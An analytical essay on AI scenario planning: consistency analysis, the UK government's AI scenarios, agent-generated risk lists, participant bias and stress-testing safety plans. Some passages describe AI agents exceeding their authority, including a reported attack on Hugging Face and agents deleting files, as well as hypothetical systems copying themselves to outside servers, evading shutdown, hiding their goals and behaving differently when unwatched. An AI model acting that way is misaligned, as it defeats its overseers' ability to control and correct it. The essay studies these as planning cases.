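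The analysts first score how much each value of a factor promotes or hinders each value of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. Then they take one combination of values and add up the scores that act on each factor. The combination is consistent if the total for every factor favours the value it already has.

This example uses three of the UK's factors. The Government Office for Science describes these influences in its annex, but the numbers are invented. A positive number favours strong cooperation or security, and a negative number favours weak cooperation or security.

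| Value | Effect on cooperation | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | −2 | −1 |
| Low capability | 0 | +1 |
| Strong cooperation | | +2 |
| Weak cooperation | | −2 |
| Strong security | 0 | |
| Weak security | +1 | |

High capability hurts cooperation because it encourages an arms race. Weak security helps cooperation a little, because serious accidents can persuade governments to work together. Nothing in this example influences capability, so it can take either value.

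Take-Off combines high capability with weak cooperation and weak security. The total for cooperation is −2 + 1 = −1, and the total for security is −1 − 2 = −3. Both totals are negative, which favours the weak state, so neither factor changes and the combination is consistent.

When high capability is combined with strong cooperation and strong security, the total for cooperation is −2 + 0 = −2, so the arms race would break the cooperation down. This combination is inconsistent, and so are the other two with high capability. The analysis therefore supports the UK team's choice of take-off scenario.

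But the annex also says that high capability could mobilise cooperation. If the analysts find this more convincing and change the first score in the table from −2 to +1, the total for cooperation in the Take-Off combination becomes +2, so weak cooperation wouldn't last. With strong cooperation and strong security, both totals would be +1, so both would last. The only consistent take-off would then be the cooperative and secure one that the UK set leaves out.

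The method is therefore more useful for finding the judgements a set depends on than for deciding which scenarios belong in it. It can also reveal consistent combinations that planners had overlooked. But it takes a lot of work, since six factors need 120 scores with two values each and 750 with five. Abdelwahed and colleagues add that the method yields only an end state, without the events that lead to it.

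### Searching for every reachable outcome

Abdelwahed and colleagues designed a program, Polyscene, to supply those events. Besides the Panama Canal, they tried it on possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The model allowed 65 kinds of action, from public statements to attacks, with rules about when a country would take them. Each story could have up to five events. A script worked out the countries' relations on 1 January 2021, mostly from the previous week's news.

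The program found eight combinations of wars that the model could reach. Five pairs of countries fought in at least one of them. Iran fought Ukraine, Israel and the United States, and Russia fought Ukraine and the United States. By 1 January 2026, three of these wars had actually happened, between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in all eight combinations had gone to war.

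Much of this success came from knowing which pairs were already on bad terms in January 2021. The model classed seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense at the start, and all three wars were among those seven. Someone who picked five of the seven at random would include all three wars about 29% of the time, compared with about 2% for someone who picked five of all 15.

The researchers also ran the program after the wars had begun, on six countries that included all the combatants. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test, which seems right.

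The stories are less accurate than the list of wars. In one, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks. In another, Iran starts a war by striking the United States, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. A government that had prepared for these stories would have watched for the wrong warning signs.

The set also leaves out some combinations of wars that happened at the same time. The war in Ukraine was still going on when the United States and Iran fought in June 2025, but no story of five events includes both wars. When the researchers allowed seven events, the number of outcomes rose from eight to 11, and one of the new outcomes included both. Polyscene's coverage is complete in that it returns every outcome that its model can reach within the event limit and that meets its criteria for a scenario, but this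 coverage depends on the choice of model and limit.

A second case shows how much the limit matters. The researchers modelled a European manufacturer that gets its parts through the Suez Canal. The resulting set included the diversion of container ships, which began in December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea, but not the production halts that followed. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late.

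The model allowed a manufacturer to stop production, but only after six events: a disruption, three late deliveries, and two steps in which the manufacturer used up its stock. No stoppage appeared even when scenarios could contain seven events, though a longer scenario might have included one. The Panama railway could not have appeared in a scenario of any length, because it was never in the model.

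### Comparing the AI sets with what happened

The AI sets have both kinds of gap. The UK's list includes take-off and international cooperation, but no scenario combines them, which is the same kind of gap as the production stoppage. Other events since 2023 involved things missing from the lists themselves.

In its first report, the UK Government Office for Science warned that parts of its scenarios might soon become dated, and the "AI Disappoints" scenario did. In that scenario, AI improves more slowly than many expected, and investors look for the next big development. The 2026 report says AI can already work with high autonomy and beats experts in some fields. Its annex on the revisions concludes that AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

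Not every revision was a response to events. The team raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about job losses because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it, which was as true in 2023 as in 2026.

Although AI and geopolitics had changed a great deal, the team made only one change to its factors, splitting labour displacement from adoption. The team may have chosen its factors well in 2023, or factors such as "capability" and "global cooperation" may be so broad that almost any event fits under one of them. A list of such broad factors will rarely look incomplete, even if the stories leave out many specific events.

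Two developments from the summer of 2026 allow a more specific test. AI agents exceeded their authority, most notably when OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, and developers paused some of their training.

The 2026 UK set, published in June, did include agents that exceed their authority before any take-off. Open Frontier has rogue systems, although its AI is no more capable than that in Slow Burn, where agents unexpectedly delete emails and documents. Neither story has a leading developer lose control of its own agents during its own tests, which would be the closest match to the Hugging Face attack. Take-Off comes nearer, with a leaked memo that suggests the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but by then AI outperforms experts at almost everything.

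No developer in the five narratives pauses training. When progress slows, it is because of shortages of computing power and data, the limits of current methods, or a conflict that disrupts supply chains. The closest example of voluntary restraint is in Take-Off, where notable developers stop releasing open-weight models but keep building more powerful systems.

The list of factors may explain this better than the team's rule against UK government action, which doesn't rule out a company pausing on its own. The Government Office for Science divides capability into eight parts, including computing power, data and automated research, but none covers whether developers want to continue. The Centre for Future Generations' nine factors also leave this out, and the closest is the safety agreement between governments.

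The idea of a pause was not new. In its first report, the Government Office for Science mentioned that prominent researchers had called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It also listed the pace of change among the trade-offs governments would face. But the short summaries of the five 2023 scenarios don't mention a pause.

Two events can't show whether a set is good, because every set leaves out nearly everything that later happens, and the omissions are easy to pick out afterwards. In a fairer test, people who hadn't seen the set would list important events as they occurred, and evaluators would then count how many the set had prepared its users for. An omission matters only if the missing event could change a decision. A pause could, because a government might have to decide whether to verify it, encourage other companies to join it, or fund safety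 research while it lasted.

Adding a pause to the UK set would take little work. Each of the six existing factors has a low and a high value, so a pause could accompany any of 12 values. Alternative endings to Slow Burn and Take-Off would pair a pause with all of them except open access and strong cooperation. In Slow Burn, a pause might go almost unnoticed. In Take-Off, the leaked memo could persuade the American partnership to stop training while China was close behind, and officials could work out what they would want the UK to do next.

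## How the people who take part change the findings

The UK's scenarios left out a pause in AI training, although prominent researchers had publicly called for one. Another group of participants might have included it. Researchers can find out how much a set of futures depends on who writes it by giving the same task to different people and comparing the results, and two studies of AI have done roughly that.

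### The same task for experts, laypeople and AI agents

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that starts with one development and traces its possible consequences, then the consequences of each of those. The study applied it to four uses of AI, ranging from an existing product to one that is only an idea: a chatbot companion for lonely people, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a "death app" that would match people who want assisted dying with providers.

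For each use, six AI agents answered three rounds of questions. All six ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini, but each had a different attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic", and none could see the others' answers. In the last round they had to name a systemic consequence, meaning one large enough to affect international markets, public health or society as a whole. The researchers then used language models to separate risks from benefits and remove duplicates. They ran the whole process 30 times for each use.

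An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy, condensed to 27 distinct risks, and 110 for the griefbot, condensed to 47. The researchers also recruited 42 experts and 42 laypeople, who worked through the same rounds individually on a website. Some could ask an AI for suggestions.

| Who did the exercise | Distinct risks per use |
|---|---|
| Six AI agents, average run | 27–47 |
| 24 experts without AI help | 7–17 |
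| 24 laypeople without AI help | 14–20 |
| 18 experts with AI help | 23–32 |
| 18 laypeople with AI help | 13–23 |

The agents' totals include a lot of repetition. A published list of 21 risks from the chatbot companion has separate entries for the burden on healthcare systems from declining health, from declining mental health and from mental health emergencies. A person who had written one of these probably wouldn't have added the other two. In a run that the researchers describe in detail, removing duplicates cut the list only from 27 risks to 25.

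The groups also described different kinds of risks. The agents wrote like officials, about compliance costs, fragmented regulation and courts overloaded with lawsuits over AI avatars. Laypeople wrote about what might happen to a particular person, such as dying, losing a job or no longer knowing what was real. Neither the experts nor the laypeople named any political or economic risks, and the agents named no environmental ones.

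Seven leaders in relevant fields then read the agents' lists for the toy, the griefbot and the death app, and added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would hear of it. Others pointed to children's grief when a company discontinues a toy, and to the electronic waste. One leader worried that local governments might use the death app to pressure vulnerable people.

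These additions are easier to act on than most of the agents' entries. The question about abuse leads to a decision about what a toymaker must report and to whom. An entry in which children's emotional intelligence suffers "broadly" and social conflict rises is much harder to act on.

### What the ratings can't show

Fröhling and colleagues also had 290 experts rate the risks without knowing where they came from. A panel of 170 rated the agents' risks, and a separate panel of 120 rated the people's. The first panel judged 103 of the agents' 110 risks to be systemic. The second judged a much smaller share of the risks that people had written without AI help to be systemic. It counted all of the risks experts had written for the death app as systemic, but only 12% of those they had written for the griefbot. The panels also rated the people's risks as less original than the agents', but more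 likely and more severe.

Some of this gap may exist because the second panel was stricter. The agents also had an advantage on the systemic rating because their instructions told them to write about consequences on that scale, and language models tend to follow such instructions closely. People using the website went through similar steps but may have gone back to writing about what they knew.

The choice of judges affects the findings. The leaders accepted only about 75% of the agents' risks as systemic, and they disagreed. For the death app, one leader accepted 58% of the risks and another accepted 92%.

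The ratings don't show which risks are real. The death app doesn't exist, so nobody can check what it does. Even for the chatbot companion, the researchers collected opinions about sentences rather than evidence of harm. One leader doubted that anyone could trace a collapse of social cohesion back to griefbots, however serious it would be.

The likelihood ratings are especially hard to interpret because most of the agents' risks are chains of events. In one entry for the toy, young people become worse at critical thinking, which weakens innovation and democracy. If the first event had a 40% chance of happening and a 50% chance of leading to the second, the chain would have a 20% chance. Yet the average ratings for the agents' risks were well above the midpoint of the scale for all four uses. Raters may have judged only the first event, or how reasonable the sentence sounded.

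A better test would take years. Researchers could store the lists for the toy, which companies already sell in trial versions, and later check which harms had occurred and who had foreseen them. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that different participants write different lists, but it doesn't show whose list a planner should trust.

### Three groups write about the news

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked residents of the European Union to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news within five years. They analysed 119 stories, of which 35 came from news consumers, 41 from content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 from people who worked in information technology.

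All three groups worried about inaccurate reporting, fake news, polarisation and lost jobs. The news consumers wrote far more than the others about harm to people's well-being, including depression after online harassment. They also wrote the most about whether anyone could still trust the news, while content creators concentrated on its quality. The researchers associate security problems with the technology developers, but one of the examples they give, a hacked radio station, comes from a news consumer's story.

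These differences are plausible, but the instructions may have produced some of them. Participants had to write about a main character who shared their role, so consumers wrote about consumers and developers about developers. The researchers introduced this rule because people in an earlier trial had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. The rule may have improved the stories, but it makes it hard to distinguish what developers worry about from what they think a story about a developer should contain. A follow-up study could randomly assign the main character's role within each group.

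A rare theme can also be missing from a group's stories by chance. For example, none of the 41 content creators wrote about people losing their autonomy to machines. If 5% of all content creators would write about this, there would still be about a 12% chance that a group of 41 included none of them.

### How much say participants usually have

People can take part in a scenario exercise without having much influence over it. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from ten years of computing research that used scenarios to explore new technologies. They sorted the papers by how much power the participants had:

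| Level | What participants could do | Papers | Who wrote the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the researchers wrote and judged everything | 3 | The researchers |
| Consult | Rank, choose or comment on fixed options | 21 | Experts in 19, experts and non-experts together in 2 |
| Include | Change options that the researchers had drafted | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, both in 6, language models in 2 |
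| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, both in 7 |
| Own | Lead the work and decide the outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

In 24 of the 59 papers (about 41%), participants couldn't change the options at all. Barnett and colleagues report that non-experts played a crucial role in 64% of the papers, but this includes papers in which non-experts only evaluated what experts had written. Non-experts helped write the scenarios in 47%. Researchers also often wrote the scenarios themselves, based on what they had seen or heard from participants, which is another way their own beliefs can influence the scenarios.

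The Centre for Future Generations' experts probably belong at the "include" level. Their comments led to the second Arms Race ending, but the team had chosen the factors and grouped the combinations before showing them drafts. Someone who receives ten stories to comment on is more likely to suggest improvements to those ten than to notice that an important combination has been discarded.

When people join may matter as much as how many join, because twenty people who help choose the factors can change every scenario in the set, while a hundred who comment on the finished text may change only some details.

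### Who made the AI sets

Two other projects are useful to compare with the sets from the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, published two futures under the title *AI Pathways*. In one, people get most of the benefits of AGI from powerful tools that don't act on their own. In the other, called d/acc, progress is decentralised and prioritises defensive technologies. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* in 2025. *AI 2027* tells one detailed story of very rapid progress with two possible endings, in which companies and countries either keep racing or slow down.

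| Maker | Who was asked | What the set includes | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2023 set | More than 70 experts | Five scenarios for 2030 | New UK policies and largely benign futures |
| Centre for Future Generations | 20 experts from academia, civil society and government | Five scenarios with two endings each | Experts employed in industry, and powerful open models that do no large-scale harm |
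| Foresight Institute | 26 named contributors, 13 for each future | Tool AI and decentralised defence | Futures dominated by a race to AGI or by centralised control |
| AI Futures Project | Outside reviewers and participants in war games | One story with a race ending and a slowdown ending | A future in which progress stalls |

The differences in the third column may result from those in the second. For example, the Foresight Institute interviewed people interested in tool AI and d/acc and wrote hopeful stories about both. The AI Futures Project's writers expected rapid progress and wrote a story about it.

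But a correlation between a scenario's makers and its content does not prove bias. The makers of a fast scenario may expect fast progress because they have studied the evidence well. An organisation may also pick its subject first and then look for people who know about it. Anyone who wanted to describe d/acc would ask Vitalik Buterin, the idea's best-known advocate and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Foresight Institute says it chose its two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail, while AGI and short timelines already get plenty of attention.

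The four projects also differed in purpose, date and format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the participants. To isolate it, researchers would have to assign people to panels at random, give every panel the same brief and have outsiders compare the results without knowing which panel wrote them. Even then, a large difference between panels would show that participants matter, but not which panel was right.

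Findings about participants' preferences can easily mislead. The researchers who described the tool AI future reported that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred such a future, at least for the near term. A reader replied that he had surveyed two online forums and found little support for banning AI agents, with only one vote out of 39 for a ban on one of them. The experts may have been an unusual group, but they were also stating a preference for now, while the forum users were voting on a ban that might last forever. One of the researchers suggested that the experts would have answered differently if the choice had been permanent.

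### Experts who appear more than once

The Centre for Future Generations excluded contributors with direct industry affiliations to protect its independence from commercial interests. This is a reasonable precaution, since an AI company's employees may not want to describe a future in which their company causes a disaster. But it also leaves out people who know things that outsiders don't, such as how a company decides whether to delay a release. The Foresight Institute instead included contributors from Anthropic, Google and DeepMind.

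Experts might also lean the same way for reasons other than commercial interest. The Centre's appendix names 18 people, including three of its senior fellows, although the text refers to 20 experts. (The missing two may belong to Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, which the Centre thanks for contributing several experts but doesn't mention in the appendix.) Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project are among the 18. The Centre also used projections from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its estimates of computing power, and drew ideas from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

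There is nothing improper about this, since Kokotajlo and Lifland know the subject well. But the Centre's Take-off scenario and *AI 2027* are not independent, because some of the same people worked on both. A minister who found a similar take-off in each might wrongly think that two teams had reached the same conclusion separately.

### Where expert bias could come from

Barnett and colleagues warn that experts are prone to bias when they look ahead, citing *Expert biases in technology foresight* by Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020). Fröhling and colleagues summarise several mechanisms proposed by psychologists that could contribute. People give too little weight to distant outcomes and underestimate the time and resources that long projects need. They misjudge feedback and gradual accumulation, and often ignore rare catastrophes. They also think more abstractly about things that seem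 far away, which makes it harder to see how one failure would lead to another.

People in general have these tendencies, so replacing experts with laypeople wouldn't remove them. The tendencies can also push judgments in different directions. The same AI researcher could expect AGI too early because they underestimate how long projects take, and worry about it too little because they ignore rare catastrophes. A planner who knows that a panel is biased therefore doesn't know whether to make the scenarios faster or slower, or more or less dangerous.

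The way participants are selected adds to these problems. In the Futures Wheel study, two of the seven leaders came from a mailing list at the researchers' own organisation and then referred the others. People tend to recommend colleagues they respect, who often share their outlook. The Centre for Future Generations reports that some key experts couldn't take part because it took too much time, and that some perspectives may be underrepresented. Field's survey suggests that beliefs about whether AI is controllable tend to go with beliefs about when AGI should arrive, so a panel that leans one way on the first question may also lean one way on the second.

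### The worldviews inside ALARM

A scenario can contain many beliefs that its readers don't notice, as in ALARM, a European research project on threats to biodiversity. *Behind the Scenarios* (Spangenberg, 2018) sets out the assumptions behind the project's three main scenarios. GRAS is a growth strategy with deregulation and free trade. BAMBU continues the EU's existing policies and carries out those it has already adopted. SEDG starts from goals for sustainable development and works backwards to the policies that would achieve them.

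| | GRAS | BAMBU | SEDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about nature | Other kinds of capital can replace natural resources, and damage is reversible | Some natural resources are irreplaceable | The Earth has limits, and permanent growth is impossible |
| Idea of justice | Reward for performance | Equal opportunity | Meeting people's needs |
| Attitude to science | Experts tell those in power the truth | A mixture | Citizens and scientists deliberate together |
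| Result for biodiversity | Worst | Losses probably slow down but continue | Best, though some species still disappear |

A reader who sees only the last row might conclude that free trade and deregulation are bad for wildlife. That may well be true, but the comparison is confounded, like the one between Take-Off and the other UK scenarios. SEDG also has an advantage from the start because its policies were chosen to meet environmental goals. (Even so, it didn't save every species, so its result wasn't entirely built in.)

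The set also seems to lack a world in which the supporters of GRAS are right that environmental problems largely solve themselves once the economy works properly. If the ecological models had been built on this assumption, GRAS would presumably have done much better. In the terms of Costanza's table, ALARM tested the optimists' policy only in a world where the optimists are wrong. Ecologists may have excellent reasons to think we live in such a world, but the result will not persuade someone who disagrees with them.

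According to Spangenberg, recommendations based on GRAS appeal to business and to economic and fiscal policymakers, while those based on SEDG appeal to civil society and other policymakers. In survey data from the EU's 15 western members at the time, about 9% of the public supported the limited welfare state assumed in GRAS, and 30% supported the broader one in BAMBU. Another 57% wanted the state to do still more, and SEDG includes some of what they wanted. Spangenberg's comparison also covers a conservative model of welfare, in which families and communities play the central role, but this model has no scenario of its own.

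Publishing tables like these would let a finance ministry see whether it disagreed with a scenario set's ecological or economic assumptions, though the set would still contain those beliefs. The makers of AI scenario sets could do the same with little effort, for example by stating whether a scenario assumes that companies respond to accidents, or that governments can tell when a rival has fallen behind.

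### Separate teams

One remedy is to have several teams write scenarios from the same brief without seeing each other's drafts. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of overlooking some important event. If three teams work independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If they use the same experts and reports, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could stay close to 60%.

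Discussion between teams can improve their scenarios but make them less independent. The Centre for Future Generations took part in a network in which researchers regularly criticised each other's scenarios, which probably helped them find mistakes. Teams could stay independent at first and still benefit from criticism by finishing their first drafts separately and then exchanging them. A team that wanted to keep industry out of its main panel could also ask a second panel, made up of company employees, to write separate scenarios, and then publish how the two sets differ.

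Separate teams won't agree on everything, and someone still has to decide which scenarios to use. The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center had two sets to choose from and preferred their own. An organisation that pays for a second set should decide beforehand what it will do if it dislikes it.

### Opponents working together

A planner could instead bring together people with opposing views, hoping they would correct each other's mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). One group was made up of domain experts concerned about AI, and the other mainly of sceptical superforecasters. The two groups discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and tried to identify events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

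Their views hardly changed. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics, so the concerned group's figure was still more than 160 times higher. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

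The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader range of harms. The concerned gave a median chance of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon serious harm could come and how extreme it would be.

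This result is less disappointing for scenario planning than for someone who needs a single probability, because a scenario set can include both views. Each side could write the future it expects, then check whether the other had described its position fairly. A sceptic could point out where a take-off story skips a difficult step, and a concerned expert could ask why nothing goes wrong in the sceptic's story. They could also agree on early signs that would distinguish the two futures, even if they expected to see different ones. With 22 participants, the study can't show how most experts would respond to such an exercise, but it gives planners little reason to wait for a consensus.

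### Scenarios written by AI

Language models can add more viewpoints cheaply, but people simulated by the same model may share the same blind spots. Two of the 59 papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed used scenarios written by language models, and in both cases people could then respond to the scenarios.

The Futures Wheel study shows one way a model can slant the findings. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the last round were risks. Fröhling and colleagues then gave the agents six attitudes, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", and the optimistic agents contributed more benefits. The list became more balanced, but the researchers had set that balance by choosing the attitudes. A team that chose four pessimistic attitudes and two optimistic ones would probably get a list with more risks.

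Changing the attitudes did little to widen the range of subjects. The researchers found that GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 all wrote mostly about social consequences and almost never about the environment. GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini, so a better model may write a longer list that still leaves out much the same subjects. Running one model repeatedly didn't help much either. The mix of subjects was nearly identical each time, and the number of new risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs. This shows that the model had little more to add, though people could still think of cases it had missed, such as the child who confides in a toy.

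Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents for breadth and people for judgement. Several leaders liked starting from a list rather than a blank page. But the researchers acknowledge that a ready-made list can steer people towards the model's ideas. A planning team could avoid some of this by asking its members to write their own lists before showing them the AI's. It could then record what each source contributed, so that readers could see which futures people had thought of and which came only from the model.

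## Testing safety plans against a set and reading the scores

In a stress test, a team works through how its plan would fare in each scenario. The most useful result is a list of where the plan fails and why. A score such as "works in four of five scenarios" is shorter and easier to remember, but it can change even when the plan and the future stay the same.

### A stress test, step by step

The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenario set includes six prompts for readers, labelled Ask, Plan, Test, Consider, Discuss and Identify. A team using them asks how it would meet its objectives in a scenario, how it would know that the scenario was starting to happen, and where its plan would fail. It also considers which scenario is best for its objectives, how people elsewhere would see the same scenarios, and whether its own proposal makes any of them more likely.

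In a hypothetical plan, for example, the UK requires developers to report any serious AI incident within three days, and a national team can order a system offline.

The first step is to state the plan precisely enough that it could fail. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives the example of someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI. This sounds good, but the speaker may have no idea who would do what, and trying to write the plan out as a story would reveal that.

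Next, the team places the plan in each scenario. This is one reading of how it would fare in the UK set:

| Scenario | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Works | Agents delete files or fall under attackers' control, but the damage is limited and operators can report it |
| Open Frontier | Fails | Anyone can run a powerful open-weight model, so there may be no developer to report an incident, and rogue systems evade shutdown |
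| Augmented Growth | Works | Systems mostly do what their operators intend, and developers can partly check their reasoning |
| Transformation Economy | Doubtful | Most users rely on two American companies, and switching off a system could interrupt payments |
| Take-Off | Fails | The leading system hides its goals, so incidents look isolated and fixes seem to work |

The two failures have different causes. In Open Frontier, the national team may have nobody to give an order to. In Take-Off, nobody realises how serious the incidents are.

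The team then amends the plan. It could extend the duty to report to cloud companies, which would cover open models that run in their data centres but not those on private machines. For Transformation Economy, it could require banks and hospitals to be able to operate for a few days without AI. No reporting rule would solve the problem in Take-Off, so the team needs a different measure there, such as a limit on how much control any AI may have over critical systems. That limit would have to hold under the pressure of an arms race.

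Every amendment needs to be tested in all five scenarios, because a change that helps in one can be a burden in another. In Slow Burn, for example, hospitals would pay for backup staff they rarely needed.

Finally, the team chooses warning signs. A shrinking gap between open and closed models would point towards Open Frontier. A growing number of services that cannot run for a day without AI would point towards Transformation Economy. An obvious sign of Take-Off would be a system that behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching, but the system in that scenario is skilled at deception and might always hide this. The team therefore shouldn't wait for that sign before it limits AI's control.

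The Government Office for Science also suggests testing plans against three kinds of shock. A policy that officials expect to work might fail, for instance because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses. A trend, such as the big technology companies staying near the frontier, might stop. Or something unexpected might happen, which could be good, as in the Office's example of universal support for industry safety standards. The first kind is especially useful for testing the invented plan, which assumes that developers will report their own incidents.

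Much of this depends on the team's judgement, so it helps to have outsiders check the results. The Department of Health and Social Care asked the same questions about each of its three scenarios, including how it would affect patients and staff. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

### Liability law in one scenario and in five

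The AI Futures Project recommends a more demanding test, which it calls scenario scrutiny. A policy's author tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the author asks what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own best interests.

Its example is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause, set in the project's own story, *AI 2027*. In 2027, the American company OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its AI research 50-fold, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but will give up its lead if it shuts the system down.

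The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier in the story, but it hardly affects this decision. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally, so there may be no victim yet who could sue. If Agent-4 took over, there might be no court to award damages. The AI Futures Project worries that many people who expect a race and misaligned AI still propose measures like liability.

It concedes that liability could work well against other dangers. If criminals misuse AI, for example, courts would still be there to make the developer pay. Liability could also be a useful part of a larger package of policies. The project suggests assessing a modest policy like this by looking for a scenario in which it matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the author had to change the expected story to reach it.

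The five UK scenarios give a broader but shallower picture. In Slow Burn, where liability worries already limit how much firms use AI, a clear law could help compensate a business whose files an agent had deleted. In Open Frontier, a victim may be unable to find out who altered the model that attacked them. In Transformation Economy, competition leads firms to accept legal risks they might otherwise avoid. Take-Off has much the same problem as *AI 2027*. A legislator can learn more from comparing the scenarios than from any one of them. Liability seems to work when the harm is limited, the victim can identify the person responsible, and paying damages would hurt that person more than falling behind.

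But a team that spends only an hour on each of five scenarios could miss problems that writing a long story would reveal. When the AI Futures Project was writing a scenario about what the US government should do, it wanted the US and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer. It realised that each side would need technology to verify the other's compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop the technology, and changed its policy priorities.

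Failing the detailed test is more informative than passing it, because a determined author can probably find some story in which almost any policy succeeds. The AI Futures Project agrees that passing isn't enough, and compares it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should require but which isn't enough to win the contract. A reader objected to the question about interests because some political leaders act on pride or whim, but the project allows actors to make mistakes as long as the author explains why. One way to make the test harder is to let a critic of the policy choose what happens next.

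### Why four out of five is not robustness

This example tests two plans against a set of five scenarios, all invented. In scenarios 1 and 2, AI progress slows, and the two differ mainly in which AI companies go bankrupt. In scenarios 3 and 4, progress continues steadily, and scenario 5 is a take-off. Plan A relies on human experts to check AI systems' work, so it succeeds until AI outperforms the experts. Plan B is an expensive emergency programme that parliament would cancel if progress slowed.

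Plan A works in scenarios 1 to 4 and fails in 5. Plan B fails in 1 and 2 and works in the rest. An editor then merges the two slowdowns because they are similar. Later, a reviewer asks for separate US-led and China-led versions of the take-off.

| Set | Plan A works in | Plan B works in |
|---|---|---|
| The original five scenarios | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| After merging 1 and 2 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| After also splitting 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

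Plan B has gone from second place to first, although the plans and the possible futures are the same and only the division of those futures into stories has changed.

Comparing the plans by probability avoids this problem. Let *r* be the probability of a slowdown and *q* the probability of a take-off, and suppose progress continues steadily otherwise. Plan A works with probability 1 − *q* and plan B with probability 1 − *r*, so plan A is more likely to work whenever a slowdown is more likely than a take-off. These probabilities don't depend on how many stories the set includes about each outcome.

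A robust plan does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. The score doesn't measure this, because planners choose scenarios that are different and instructive rather than a representative sample of that range. A plan that does well in four of five scenarios doesn't necessarily do well in 80% of possible futures.

The score also gives all failures the same weight. Plan B's failure wastes money, while plan A's could be irreversible. A payoff table would show the difference.

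### Take-offs in the real sets

The UK team made a similar change in 2026, when it merged its two scenarios with the top capability score. A plan that failed only when AI was that capable would have worked in three of five scenarios in 2023 and four of five in 2026. The plan would have looked safer even though AI capabilities had "advanced dramatically" in between, according to the Government Office for Science.

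Such a plan would work in only two of the health department's three scenarios. Dropping the two slowdowns raised the share of take-offs from one in five to one in three. That was a choice about what to study, but someone who counts results will treat it as a change in how likely a take-off is.

Anyone counting the fast scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' set of five first has to decide what "fast" means for their plan. The introductory matrix separates fast from gradual progress but doesn't label each scenario as one or the other. In both Arms Race and Take-off, AI greatly speeds up AI research, so a plan that can't cope with this would fail in at least two of the five. But Arms Race turns to war in one ending and a truce in the other before either country has clearly reached superhuman AI, so a plan that fails only after AI becomes superhuman might survive that scenario.

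Neither organisation attaches probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihood is outside the scope of its report, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. It also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another. This overlap between its five scenarios seems the better reason to leave probabilities out, since probabilities can only add up to 100% if the outcomes exclude each other.

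The Centre for Future Generations has a different purpose. It chose its scenarios partly as thought-provoking starting points and, according to its methodology page, gives priority to relevance for policymaking. Özcan and colleagues likewise present the set as an aid to decisions under deep uncertainty, for which even an improbable scenario can be useful. The Centre does make one judgement about likelihood in words, listing among its takeaways that non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely.

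Leaving out probabilities is reasonable, but an official who adds up the passes implicitly gives each of the five scenarios a probability of one-fifth. The Government Office for Science doesn't recommend a total score, but it suggests that teams might prioritise actions "common to more than 1 scenario", which also means counting scenarios. This would favour an action that helps in both UK slowdowns over one that is vital in Take-Off but useless elsewhere.

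Even "equal weights" can mean two things in the UK set, because its five scenarios belong to three capability trajectories. Weighting the scenarios equally gives a take-off a weight of 20%, and weighting the trajectories equally gives it 33%.

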